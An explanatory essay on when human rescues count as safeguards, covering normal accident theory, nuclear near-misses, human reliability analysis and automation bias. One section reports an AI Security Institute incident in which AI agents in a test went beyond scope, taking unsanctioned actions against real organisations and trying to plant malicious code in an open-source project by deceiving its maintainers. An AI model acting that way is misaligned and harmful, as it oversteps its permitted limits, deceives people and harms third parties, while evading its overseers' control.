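Giving such a rescue no credit is a rule for deciding how much protection to buy. The true chance that somebody notices the smell is above zero, and over enough tanks and years somebody will. The rule still makes sense, because a depot that ignores a real chance of rescue only buys a valve it could have done without, while a depot that relies on a chance that doesn't exist may explode. A historian who wants to know why an accident did not happen needs the true chance instead.

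The UK Airprox Board, which examines incidents in which aircraft came dangerously close to each other, distinguishes between luck and action when it rates risk. Under the categories listed in its *Airprox contributory factors*, an incident can go into category C, "no risk of collision", if somebody averted the risk. If the aircraft missed each other by chance, it belongs in category A, for a serious risk of collision, although in both cases everyone landed safely. In one incident, a drone passed an Airbus A319 with a reported separation of 20 feet vertically and none horizontally, and the crew had no time to change course. The Board decided that "providence had played a major part" in the escape, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK Airprox Board concludes A319 was at “serious risk” of drone collision*.

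The UK Airprox Board does count human action as a safeguard when it is planned. It grades a set of named barriers to collision, one of which is pilots looking out for other aircraft and avoiding them. The Board's *Analysis of Airprox in UK Airspace* covers 298 incidents in 2024, 120 of which carried a risk of collision. In the 16 drone incidents that the Board could evaluate fully, only one pilot of a crewed aircraft ever knew the drone was there, and the Board concluded that lookout gives such pilots little defence against drones. The Board could find that lookout was failing because it is a specified barrier, but nobody can assess providence in the same way.

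### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied nuclear power plants and other hazardous technologies, argued that some organisations keep needing luck because their systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these "normal accidents" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

Borrie's *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, sets out the theory that parts fail in every system, and that in a complex system these failures can combine in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or cannot understand in time. Some parts also do several jobs, so one fault can cause trouble in several places at once and be very hard to diagnose.

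Perrow's other condition for disaster, besides complexity, is tight coupling, which means there is no slack between one part and the next, so what happens in one directly affects the other. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if its timetable fails, some lectures start late. In a reactor, trouble can spread faster than the operators can work out what is happening.

Complexity and tight coupling also require conflicting kinds of control. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, because only they can see what is going on. A tightly coupled system needs central control and fixed responses, because there is little time and improvising in one place can upset everything connected to it. If Perrow is right, a rescue is possible only when somebody is lucky enough both to face a failure they can recognise and to have enough slack to act.

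Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found that the organisations controlling them had all the characteristics the theory associates with accidents. The weapons had to be ready for use within minutes and yet never go off by mistake, and measures that helped with one aim tended to hurt the other. Safety also competed with other goals. Borrie describes how the US Air Force resisted extra safety devices for warheads in the 1970s because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons. The United States also kept its ageing liquid-fuelled Titan missiles in service longer than was safe, as bargaining chips for arms talks. In September 1980 a technician dropped a tool in a Titan II silo near Damascus, Arkansas. It pierced the missile, fuel leaked, and the missile exploded, but its warhead did not detonate.

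An earlier accident that people often cite as pure luck also involved a working safeguard. In 1961 two four-megaton bombs fell from a B-52 bomber over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of them began its detonation process, and a single low-voltage switch stopped it after every other safety system had failed. Somebody had designed that switch, so it was a safeguard in the engineers' sense. The luck was that the last layer held when all the others had not. An official who cited Goldsboro as proof that the weapons were safe would be right that the switch worked but would badly overestimate the margin of safety.

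Perrow's theory is also a problem for the four tests. If nobody can foresee the worst failures, nobody can specify safeguards against them in advance, and a plant that passes every audit may still have a serious accident after an unusual combination of faults. Adding layers may not help. Sagan lists redundancy among the causes of accidents because it makes a system harder to understand and encourages people to take risks. The theory instead supports simpler systems with more slack. For nuclear weapons, that could mean taking missiles off high alert, as some governments and experts have long urged.

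### Nuclear luck

Pelopidas co-wrote the Chatham House study that credited prudent individuals with averting disaster, and his own work concentrates on what their success implies about the controls around them. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) set out to give the first distinctive definition of nuclear luck, which he says political and military leaders had long acknowledged but scholars had not accounted for. He contrasts luck with control, so that luck prevented a nuclear explosion to the extent that the practices meant to prevent it did not. Kalanyos (2025) builds on this work in *What Luck Has to Do With It* and places luck where risk management falls short. Something gets past the people managing the risk, and it fails to escalate because of factors they had not taken into account.

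On this definition, one person's good judgement can be another's luck. When an officer disobeys a bad order after careful thought, the government that gave the order has been lucky, even though the officer has not been lucky in any ordinary sense.

In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. He examines three failures to learn from past crises and uses France's experience of the Cuban missile crisis as a particularly acute example. Survivorship bias is one of several sources of overconfidence that recur in his work and in Kalanyos's review of the field. Scholars write in a world where no nuclear war has happened, and this biases their conclusions about how well control works.

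Another is the habit of treating luck as a risk that leaders can measure and manage. Kalanyos gives the economist Thomas Schelling as an example. Schelling analysed brinkmanship, in which a state deliberately lets a crisis get "somewhat out of hand" to frighten its opponent. The strategy assumes that leaders can raise the danger a little without losing control of it. Schelling reportedly called colleagues who worried about how the Cuban crisis had ended "a bunch of nervous nellies".

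Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, argued for years against the idea that luck had played a part, and accepted it only late in life. Pelopidas thinks overconfidence has become a more pressing danger now that the last senior witness of the crisis has died.

He has since extended the argument to diplomacy. In OUPblog's *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, he and Kjølv Egeland say that the programme of nuclear "risk reduction" is a false promise to anyone seeking a lasting solution, though they do not object to particular measures within it.

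Pelopidas's definition is useful because it makes people ask whether the controls or something else prevented the harm. Kalanyos goes further and holds that nobody can quantify luck at all. He criticises Alan Phillips, another writer on nuclear danger, for trying to calculate it, and Sagan for writing that luck mattered in the Cuban crisis but that he did not want to overstate it. Kalanyos's position is too strong, because it would also rule out saying that the odds were bad. Yet Lebow and Pelopidas (2023), in *Facing Nuclear War*, conclude from a study of how events could have gone differently that the risk of runaway escalation was higher than people generally assume, which is a claim about odds. Sagan's caution is easier to defend, because we can be fairly sure that a planned control did not stop a particular crisis and still have a rough idea of how likely it was to end well.

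### The reply from high reliability theory

High reliability theorists accept that complex organisations have accidents but deny that accidents are inevitable. Their standard examples are air traffic control and aircraft carrier flight decks, where people do dangerous work every day with very few disasters. In Sagan's summary, even extremely hazardous technologies can be extremely safe if an organisation is designed and managed well.

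Such an organisation puts safety above its other goals. It duplicates people and equipment so that the whole can be more reliable than any part. The need for three officers' consent reduced the danger on B-59 in much the same way. The organisation lets people on the spot make decisions, but first trains them so thoroughly that they all respond to a surprise in much the same way. It also runs constant exercises and learns from simulations and its own errors.

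Sagan answered each point. He argued that safety is only one of an organisation's goals, and that organisations cannot train for operations that nobody has imagined or that are politically unpalatable. He also argued that people who fear blame file misleading reports and rewrite the history of an accident, so the organisation doesn't learn. Borrie agrees with Sagan and says there is every reason to believe that nuclear weapons organisations fall far short of high reliability.

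Part of the disagreement is hard to settle with evidence, because a high reliability theorist can respond to an accident by saying that the organisation was never a high reliability one, and a normal accident theorist can respond to a long quiet period by saying that the accident has not happened yet. Still, the airlines' results support the high reliability theorists. Airlines make millions of flights and investigate their failures fairly openly, so they have had plenty of chances to learn. Sagan has the better case on nuclear forces, which have few real alarms and a great deal of secrecy.

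The high reliability reply is also closer to the luck view than it may seem. Suppose an air force drills its warning officers until any of them would question an alarm that showed only five missiles. Their doubt is now a safeguard, because it is specified, repeatable and testable, regular drills maintain it, and it doesn't depend on who is on shift. Neither theory gives an organisation any reason to count on a rescue it has not prepared for.

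The board that investigated Buncefield drew on high reliability theory but did not rely on it alone. Its *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* include four under the heading "Operating with high reliability organisations" and nine on high-integrity systems for keeping fuel in the tanks. An annex explains the case for independent, automatic overflow prevention.

### Why error is a poor filter

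Rescuers such as Gervase Cowell, who did not pass on the false signal from Moscow in 1962, had reasons for what they did. A rescue by an actual blunder is much weaker protection, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a machine's commands is wrong, and a clumsy operator blocks some commands at random by pressing the wrong key. On average, the operator blocks 9,999 good commands for every wrong one. Being clumsier doesn't improve this ratio. To stop half of the wrong commands, the operator would have to block half of all commands.

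A person who can tell good commands from bad does better than one who blocks at random. Let *h* be the chance that this person blocks a wrong command and *f* the chance that they block a good one. For each wrong command they stop, they block 9,999 × *f*/*h* good ones. If they block at random, *f* equals *h* and the number is 9,999 again.

| Who blocks | Wrong commands blocked (*h*) | Good commands blocked (*f*) | Good commands blocked for each wrong one stopped |
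|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy operator | 1% | 1% | 9,999 |
| Very clumsy operator | 50% | 50% | 9,999 |
| Skilled but cautious reviewer | 90% | 1% | 111 |
| Skilled and highly selective reviewer | 90% | 0.01% | 1.1 |

Deviation therefore helps only to the extent that it coincides with the machine's mistakes, and when mistakes are rare the match must be very close. Even the reviewer who catches 90% of wrong commands and blocks only 1% of good ones still stops 111 good commands for every bad one. An officer who misdials the hotline in a panic would be just as likely to misdial during a real attack, so his error is unrelated to whether the machine is wrong. Random typing errors helped in the lending example only because the program was wrong so often and one approval was enough.

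Blocking commands at random can still be worthwhile when a wrong command would do extreme harm. If 1 in 10,000 commands is wrong, random blocking stops an average of 9,999 good commands for every wrong one. It therefore reduces the overall loss only if a wrong command does more than 9,999 times as much harm as blocking a good one. For example, if delaying a good payment costs £1, random blocking is worthwhile once a wrong payment costs more than £9,999. A command that might flood a town could easily pass that threshold if blocking a good one meant only a few minutes' delay.

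But if blocking one command at random does more good than harm on average, so does blocking every other command, and an operator who blocks 1% of them gets only 1% of the available benefit. A designer can get all of it with a fail-safe default, the harmless state a system enters when something breaks or nobody responds. Here, the machine would do nothing until a person, or a check that does better than chance, confirmed the command.

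This assumes that each blocked command loses the same amount of value. A machine that never acts may be worthless, so the loss could rise steeply as the operator blocks more commands, and the best policy might then be to block only some of them. Even so, a fixed limit or a random number generator would do this more dependably than human error. The default also requires that doing nothing is safe, which is not true of an airliner in flight.

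### The AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, recently refused to count a rescue as protection. In the summer of 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models, giving them open internet access and switching off some of the developers' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), agents went beyond the scope of the test in 10 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project by deceiving its maintainers.

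A human maintainer of the project refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and acknowledged that human judgement and ordinary good practice had stopped the worst outcomes. But it wrote that in several cases the margin had been narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The refusal was luck for AISI, although for the open-source project it was a planned check that worked, because maintainers review code in order to reject bad code. AISI had not arranged for the maintainer to be there, had no way of testing how carefully they reviewed code, and could not have known if the project had stopped reviewing contributions. Its own security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour, but the agent had already approached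 the project.

The incident is weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch such an attempt. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not 19 independent tests of reviewers. AISI also cautions that its own choices helped make the behaviour possible, that it cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and that it does not yet know how far the agent understood that it was acting on the real world. None of this gave AISI a reason to rely on a maintainer to catch the next attempt. It is adding finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an action during a test, and it now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

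## The view that human intervention can be counted, within strict limits

AISI did not count the open-source maintainer as a safeguard because it had not arranged for anyone to review the code. Most safety engineers would agree, but they would add that an organisation can arrange such a check, estimate how often it will fail, and then count it. On this view, a human operator is a component with a failure rate, just as a pump is. The operator's rate is harder to estimate because it varies with the time available, the training and the quality of the instruments. But an engineer who leaves it out is still making an assumption, usually that the operator always succeeds or always fails.

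A human error probability is the chance that a person will fail at a given task on a given occasion. Engineers estimate it using human reliability analysis, and many of the field's best-known methods come from nuclear power.

### From a task to a probability

Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980, final version 1983) sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The analyst breaks the job into steps and draws them as a tree that branches at each step into success and failure. The analyst gives each failure branch a probability and adjusts it for the working conditions. The analyst then accounts for recovery, the chance that somebody notices the error and corrects it before it matters, and multiplies the probabilities along each path.

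In one of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician checks the calibration of three instruments. One time in a hundred, he sets up his test equipment wrongly. The first instrument then looks out of adjustment, so he "corrects" it. When the second also looks wrong, they judge that nine times in ten he becomes suspicious and rechecks his equipment. If he doesn't, they assume he never will. The chance that he miscalibrates all three is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. An analyst who treated the three as independent errors, each with a chance of one in a hundred, would get one in a million.

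They then refine the example by assuming that half of the set-up errors are large, and that a large error would alert the technician 90% of the time at the first instrument and 99% of the time at the second. That lowers the answer to about one in 2,000. The result depends almost entirely on how suspicious the analyst thinks technicians are.

A full THERP analysis takes a lot of time and training, so the NRC also uses a shorter method called SPAR-H. *Human Error Quantification Using Performance Shaping Factors in the SPAR-H Method* (Blackman, Gertman and Boring, 2008) describes how the analyst starts from two base rates. The failure rate is one in 100 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do) and one in 1,000 for a simple action, such as operating a switch. The analyst then multiplies these rates by up to eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures,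 equipment design, fitness for duty and the way the plant organises its work. Some of the multipliers for diagnosis are large.

| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| More than twice the time needed, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 |
| Barely enough time | 10 |
| High stress, such as several unexpected alarms at once | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 |
| Less than six months' training or experience | 10 |
| No procedure for the task | 50 |
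| Missing or misleading instruments | 50 |

Suppose a high-level alarm sounds on a fuel tank and the operator has to recognise the problem and close a valve. In ordinary conditions the two base rates add up to 0.011, so the operator fails about one time in 90. If there is barely enough time and several other alarms are sounding, the chance of a wrong diagnosis rises to 0.01 × 10 × 2, or one in five.

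If there is also no procedure, the product is 10, but a probability can't exceed 1. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, give NRC analysts a correction for such cases. With a base rate *p* and a combined multiplier *M*, the corrected figure is *pM* / (*p*(*M* − 1) + 1), or 0.91 here. They also warn analysts not to count one difficulty twice. A complicated task takes longer, for example, but that alone doesn't justify penalizing it for both complexity and lack of time.

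These numbers are less precise than they look. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced most of the original multipliers to THERP's tables and the rest to expert judgement. The multipliers that lower the estimated error probability under good conditions have no direct link to data. Boring and Blackman also caution that the factors may not multiply or act independently. The estimates also depend on the analyst. The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* noted in 2005 that practitioners treated human performance inconsistently, and estimates for similar actions at different plants have differed by orders of magnitude.

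An estimated failure rate of one in five is therefore better evidence that the operator needs more time than that he will fail at exactly that rate. Regulators still find the methods useful enough to keep. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), its current handbook for judging the seriousness of plant events, covers both SPAR-H and a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA.

### Credit for answering an alarm

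When engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots assess protection layers, they commonly use the rough assumption that an operator answering an alarm fails one time in ten. They therefore count the operator's response as making an accident ten times rarer.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets conditions for counting an operator's response to an alarm as protection. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, HSE guidance for inspectors last updated in December 2020, uses the term "highly managed alarm" for an alarm that a company counts on to prevent a major accident. Such an alarm needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than one that only protects equipment or product quality. If the company claims that the alarm reduces risk by a factor of more than 10, HSE treats the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented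 system, in the same class as an automatic shutdown and under the same engineering standard.

HSE leaves companies to work out how reliable their operators are through human reliability analysis, which it describes as needing expert application and "subject to user error". A company must therefore defend its own figure. NRC guidance on whether a human action is feasible broadly shows what that defence has to cover: enough time, enough staff, a signal to act, procedures and training, and a location the operators can reach. If an operator can't get to the valve before the tank overflows, the company should claim no credit for the action, however well trained the operator is.

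The hardware also limits the credit. The layer consists of a sensor, an alarm, an operator, and a valve or pump the operator uses, and it fails if any one of them fails. Ordinary alarms usually run on the same control system that runs the plant. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for process safety, a company can claim a risk reduction factor of no more than 10 for such a system, and even a perfect operator can't raise that limit. If the hardware and the operator each fail one time in ten, independently, the whole layer fails 19% of the time, a risk reduction factor of only about 5. If the hardware instead fails one time in a hundred, the factor with the same operator is about 9.

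Industry practice ranges from no credit for operator intervention to a factor of 100. Giving no credit is reasonable where alarms sound all day or the operator has only a minute or two to respond. A factor of 100 is hard to justify because it requires the whole layer to fail no more than one time in a hundred, and SPAR-H's base error rates for diagnosis and action total 1.1% before any hardware failures are counted. The operator would need unusually good conditions, such as hours to respond, and much better equipment than an ordinary alarm. Even the common factor of 10 is generous when time is short. Barely adequate time alone raises the chance of a wrong diagnosis from one in a hundred to one in ten, which is the most that a factor of 10 allows for the whole layer.

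### When the reviewer shares the machine's mistake

Engineers may multiply the failure rates of two safeguards only if the failures are independent, and often they are not. Dependence, the degree to which one failure makes a second more likely, can arise when a machine and its reviewer rely on the same bad data.

Swain and Guttmann thought that complete independence between a worker and the person checking the work was very unusual, even rarer than complete dependence. They illustrated the range with a tax return. A tax firm depends completely on the customer's record of expenses, so it can't detect a believable mistake in that record, however careful its staff are. If the customer also prepares a separate return, their arithmetic errors are independent of the firm's. When someone checks their own sum by adding the column from the top again, the second attempt is highly dependent on the first.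 Adding from the bottom makes the dependence low, but not zero, because a badly written 3 may still look like an 8.

THERP reduces this range to five levels, setting the degree of dependence *d* at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. If *N* is the chance that a reviewer working independently misses an error, the chance that the reviewer misses an error the first party has already made is *d* + (1 − *d*)*N*. The reviewer automatically misses a share *d* of the first party's errors and misses the rest at the usual rate *N*.

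Suppose an automated system makes a million decisions a year, 1 in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, and a person reviews every decision. The system then makes 100 dangerous errors a year. The table shows how many get through if the reviewer alone would miss one in ten, and if a much better reviewer would miss one in a hundred.

| Dependence | Chance that the reviewer misses the error | Errors let through, *N* = 0.1 | Errors let through, *N* = 0.01 |
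|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 10 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 14.5 | 6.0 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 22.9 | 15.1 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 55 | 50.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100 | 100 |

A company that assumes independence expects 10 dangerous errors a year to get through. With high dependence, the true number is 55. Replacing the reviewer with one who is ten times better only reduces this to 50.5, while keeping the same reviewer and cutting the dependence from high to low reduces it to 14.5. So giving a reviewer a separate source of information may help more than training them to look harder at the same one. Soviet engineers did something similar after the 1983 alarm by adding a satellite with a different line of sight.

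The one-in-ten figure is only an assumption, and researchers have to measure whether people checking AI advice come close to it. Swain and Guttmann also designed their levels for pairs of human tasks, so applying them to a machine and its reviewer goes beyond the method's intended use. The underlying formula still holds for any degree of dependence, but it is difficult to know which degree to use.

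According to Swain and Guttmann, dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities. They advise analysts who are torn between two levels of dependence to choose the higher. They also note that the level can differ for different errors in the same piece of work. If the taxpayer waits a day and starts again from scratch, the new arithmetic will be almost independent of the old, but they will probably misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

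This matters for automated decisions too. Suppose 60 of the 100 dangerous errors are faulty calculations that the reviewer can check independently, and the other 40 come from bad records that the reviewer also relies on. A reviewer who misses one in ten of the faulty calculations lets through 46 errors: 6 faulty calculations and all 40 errors from bad records. Even a reviewer who caught every faulty calculation would still let through those 40.

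Adding reviewers can catch fewer errors than expected for the same reason. Three independent reviewers who each miss one error in ten would let through one dangerous error every ten years. SPAR-H's rule for people who check each other's work in series is that the second checker should have at least moderate dependence and the third at least high. At those minimum levels, the three together would let through about 1.3 dangerous errors a year, nearly 13 times as many. Whaley and colleagues say that analysts have applied this rule too widely, and that it is meant for a checker who stands beside the operator and whose relationship with the operator matters, for instance because they know and trust each other. Reviewers who approve decisions after seeing a colleague's approval on the screen may be in a similar position.

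### Where the five levels came from

Swain and Guttmann openly chose the levels to give believable answers. They first tried placing low, moderate and high dependence a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from independence to certain failure, but rejected this because even low dependence gave results too far from those for no dependence. They also considered a logarithmic scale. Under one version, two tasks that each fail three times in a thousand would, at low dependence, both fail only about four times in 100,000, which they thought unrealistically low. They settled on roughly 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance, called these interim values, and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve the problem.

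The interim values are still in use. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, object that the levels never had a documented technical basis and that analysts have applied them unchanged for over four decades. They instead estimate dependence from experiments in which student operators raised the power of a simulated nuclear reactor from 2% to 50%. They counted how often a student who failed one action also failed a later one. If half the students who fail the first action also fail the second, and hardly anyone would fail the second otherwise, the degree of dependence is about 50%.

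Their values for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of 14.3%. At those values, the reviewer in the example, who misses one error in ten, would let through between 28 and 100 of the dangerous errors.

The evidence is thin, however. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, with one or two joint failures, and one of the two results of 100% comes from a single student who failed both actions. Every pair that Yang and Park list has at least one joint failure. A pair with none would have had an estimate of zero, so the list probably makes dependence look stronger than it is. They used students because professional operators rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. The same student performed both actions, whereas a reviewer is normally a different person. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary. It gives good reason to distrust the old values,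 but setting new ones would require better evidence.

Other researchers have replaced fixed levels of dependence with a search for the reason one failure would lead to another. Whaley and colleagues trace dependence to a wrong picture of the situation that persists from one task to the next. For large, separate tasks, they want analysts to show why dependence exists before assuming it. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), part of the NRC's newer method, distinguishes three causes. The first failure may make the second task harder, for instance by using up time; both tasks may rely on the same procedure or the same misunderstanding; or they may compete for the same staff or equipment.

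*Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation for the electricity industry. Analysts look for a believable single cause that would defeat a whole group of actions, write down how it would happen, and assign it its own probability, instead of working through thousands of combinations of human failures. Peer reviewers in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws but asked for more documentation of the technical basis for choosing the groups.

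This approach suits the review of automated decisions better than the five levels do. A designer can't tell from a label of "high dependence" what to fix, but one who knows that the reviewer sees only the machine's own summary can show the reviewer the original records.

### Minimum values for strings of human actions

Multiplying several small probabilities quickly gives absurd results. Swain and Guttmann take three tasks with error probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. If the errors are independent, a crew fails at all three about once in 67 million attempts, a figure they call unbelievably low for most human activities. The failure rate rises to about once in 38,000 attempts if dependence is low between the first two tasks and high between the last two.

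But an analyst can only allow for dependence they have thought of. The NRC's 2005 guidance therefore suggested that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not be set below about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst can justify a lower figure. The guidance's reason, quoted in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016), is that it is hard to rule out other shared causes, including "random events such as even a heart attack".

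Whaley and colleagues put the rate of fatal heart attacks among men in their forties at about one in a million per hour. An analyst who claims that an operator of that age will fail only once in a million attempts is therefore claiming that he is about as likely to make a mistake on one attempt as to die of a heart attack within the hour. At probabilities that low, many other unlikely events also matter, and analysts have not included them. Whaley and colleagues also suggest a floor of 1 in 100,000 for the probability of a single human error.

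Presley and colleagues give two more reasons for a floor. First, analysts handle dependence so differently that a regulator may have little confidence in a very low figure. Second, computer models discard accident sequences below a certain probability, so if an analyst wrongly assumes independence, the sequence may be dropped before anyone reviews it.

They also explain how a floor can mislead. If two accident sequences each get the minimum of 1 in 100,000, mainly to allow for the same heart attack, the model adds the two probabilities and counts the heart attack twice. A floor can also give the same probability to a sequence in which the crew has two or three chances to recover and one in which it has four or five, and it doesn't show how the plant could improve. Neither 1 in 100,000 nor the lower floor of 1 in a million that some guidance allows has a particular technical basis.

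Their solution is to calculate the risk without the floor, apply the floor as a test, and closely examine any sequence that then affects the decision. This seems close to what the NRC intended. Whaley and colleagues consulted the NRC's writers and report that the floor was meant to make analysts consider dependence, not to set a hard limit. EPRI's new method still includes a floor, to account for causes of failure that the analysts have missed.

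The same caution applies to people who review a machine. Five independent reviewers who each miss one error in ten would together miss one in 100,000. Before a company claims a lower rate by adding a sixth reviewer, it should look for anything that could mislead all six.

### Planned responses and improvised rescues

Human reliability analysts can count a planned response, but they have to know what the person should do, what will prompt them to do it and how long they have. Presley and colleagues list the models' usual assumptions: the crew is experienced and trusts its procedures, the procedures have been tested at the plant, operators have practised them, and the necessary instruments work. Analysts usually leave deliberate violations of procedure out of the models, because they could not otherwise work out how an accident would unfold.

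This excludes much of what Hollnagel values in human work. A pilot who handles a fault that no checklist covers may have prevented an accident, but an analyst can't estimate the pilot's error rate without a defined task. Most models also leave out cases where operators make things worse by abandoning a sound procedure. An organisation that wanted credit for helpful deviations would have to subtract the harmful ones, and organisations rarely have good figures for either.

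SPAR-H can still be applied to Petrov's night. Misleading instruments multiply the base error rate for diagnosis by 50, and extreme stress multiplies it by another 5. After the correction, the chance of a wrong diagnosis is 72%, assuming he had enough time for the task. Blackman and colleagues describe a method for crews in nuclear power plants, where a correct response exists and the crew has trained for it, so the result doesn't show that such an officer would make the right call 28% of the time. SPAR-H has no multiplier for a civilian education or for doubts about a new satellite system, which by Petrov's own account made the difference, so it would assign the same 72% to an officer who trusted the computer completely.

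The American check that exposed the training tape in November 1979 is much easier to count. An analyst could time the officials' review of the raw satellite data, test it in exercises with false alarms and realistic simulated attacks, and look for faults that might corrupt both those data and the warning display. The estimate might be poor, but it would cover a check that the organisation intended to repeat.

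If an operator once stopped an overflow by noticing that two gauges disagreed, the plant can adopt a procedure that requires operators to compare them. It can count this check as a safeguard once tests show how often operators miss a disagreement.

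## The view that a human backstop can make a system more dangerous

People who hold the fourth view think that adding a human check often changes the rest of the system. Once somebody has the job of catching the machine's mistakes, designers may release a worse machine and managers may drop other protections. Engineers usually assume no such changes when they add a human check to a risk estimate.

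The automated system in the last section made 100 dangerous errors a year. A reviewer who depends heavily on the machine misses 55 of them, which is still better than having no reviewer. But suppose the company counts on the reviewer, cuts its testing short and releases a machine that makes 200 dangerous errors a year. The reviewer now misses 110, which is more than the 100 that would have gone uncaught if the company had finished testing and had no reviewer.

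If a reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors, relying on the reviewer does net harm when that reliance multiplies the number of errors by more than 1/*m*. Errors would have to rise more than tenfold if the reviewer misses one in ten, but a rise of 82% is enough if the reviewer misses 55%. The argument therefore depends on how many errors reviewers miss and how much less careful everyone else becomes because there is a reviewer.

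### The tasks left for the operator

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the best-known account of why the job is so hard. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants. She begins with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and inefficient and tries to eliminate him. But designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The designer also leaves the operator every task he cannot think how to automate, so the operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and little thought may have gone into supporting him in them.

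The operator typically has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. By the time he takes over, something has probably gone wrong, so he needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual. Yet he has had little practice, because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly from a machine has to act without that preparation.

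Monitoring is no easier, and Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task". The operator has to check a controller that the company installed because it does the job better than the operator. A computer applies fixed rules faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following the rules correctly. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. And if the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no obvious basis for rejecting its decisions.

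Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong, since she allows that an operator can judge whether a decision is broadly acceptable. A person who is worse than the machine on average may also catch some of its errors. Petrov could not have recalculated the satellite's signal, but he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. This kind of check only works if the person has relevant knowledge that the machine lacks. An operator who sees only the machine's output is much closer to the position Bainbridge describes.

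Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response where a failure develops within seconds, but she does not conclude that plants should do without operators. If engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American soldiers operating the Patriot air-defence system served as a human backstop, with very little time to act. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its software classifies them. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies threats, but an operator has to order each engagement.

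Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing both crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of an American F/A-18. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. A British inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar, and that the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

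The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the board found a series of failures, "some human and some machine", and faulted the system's displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made that mode the default. Critics also said the training relied on rote drills instead of practice in using judgement.

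In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the attack on a wrongly identified target. Kahn and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. In reliability analysis terms, the soldiers depended almost completely on the machine.

The shootdowns are good evidence that the human check added little, but weaker evidence that it made matters worse, because Patriot would presumably have fired at the same aircraft in automatic mode. The check would have done net harm if commanders had accepted poor classification software because a person could approve or stop each shot, but whether they did is unclear from the published findings.

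Giving people more authority does not reliably solve the problem either. The US Navy's Aegis system works much like Patriot, but the Navy trains its sailors to make more decisions themselves. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, already fighting Iranian boats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

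### The Tempe crash

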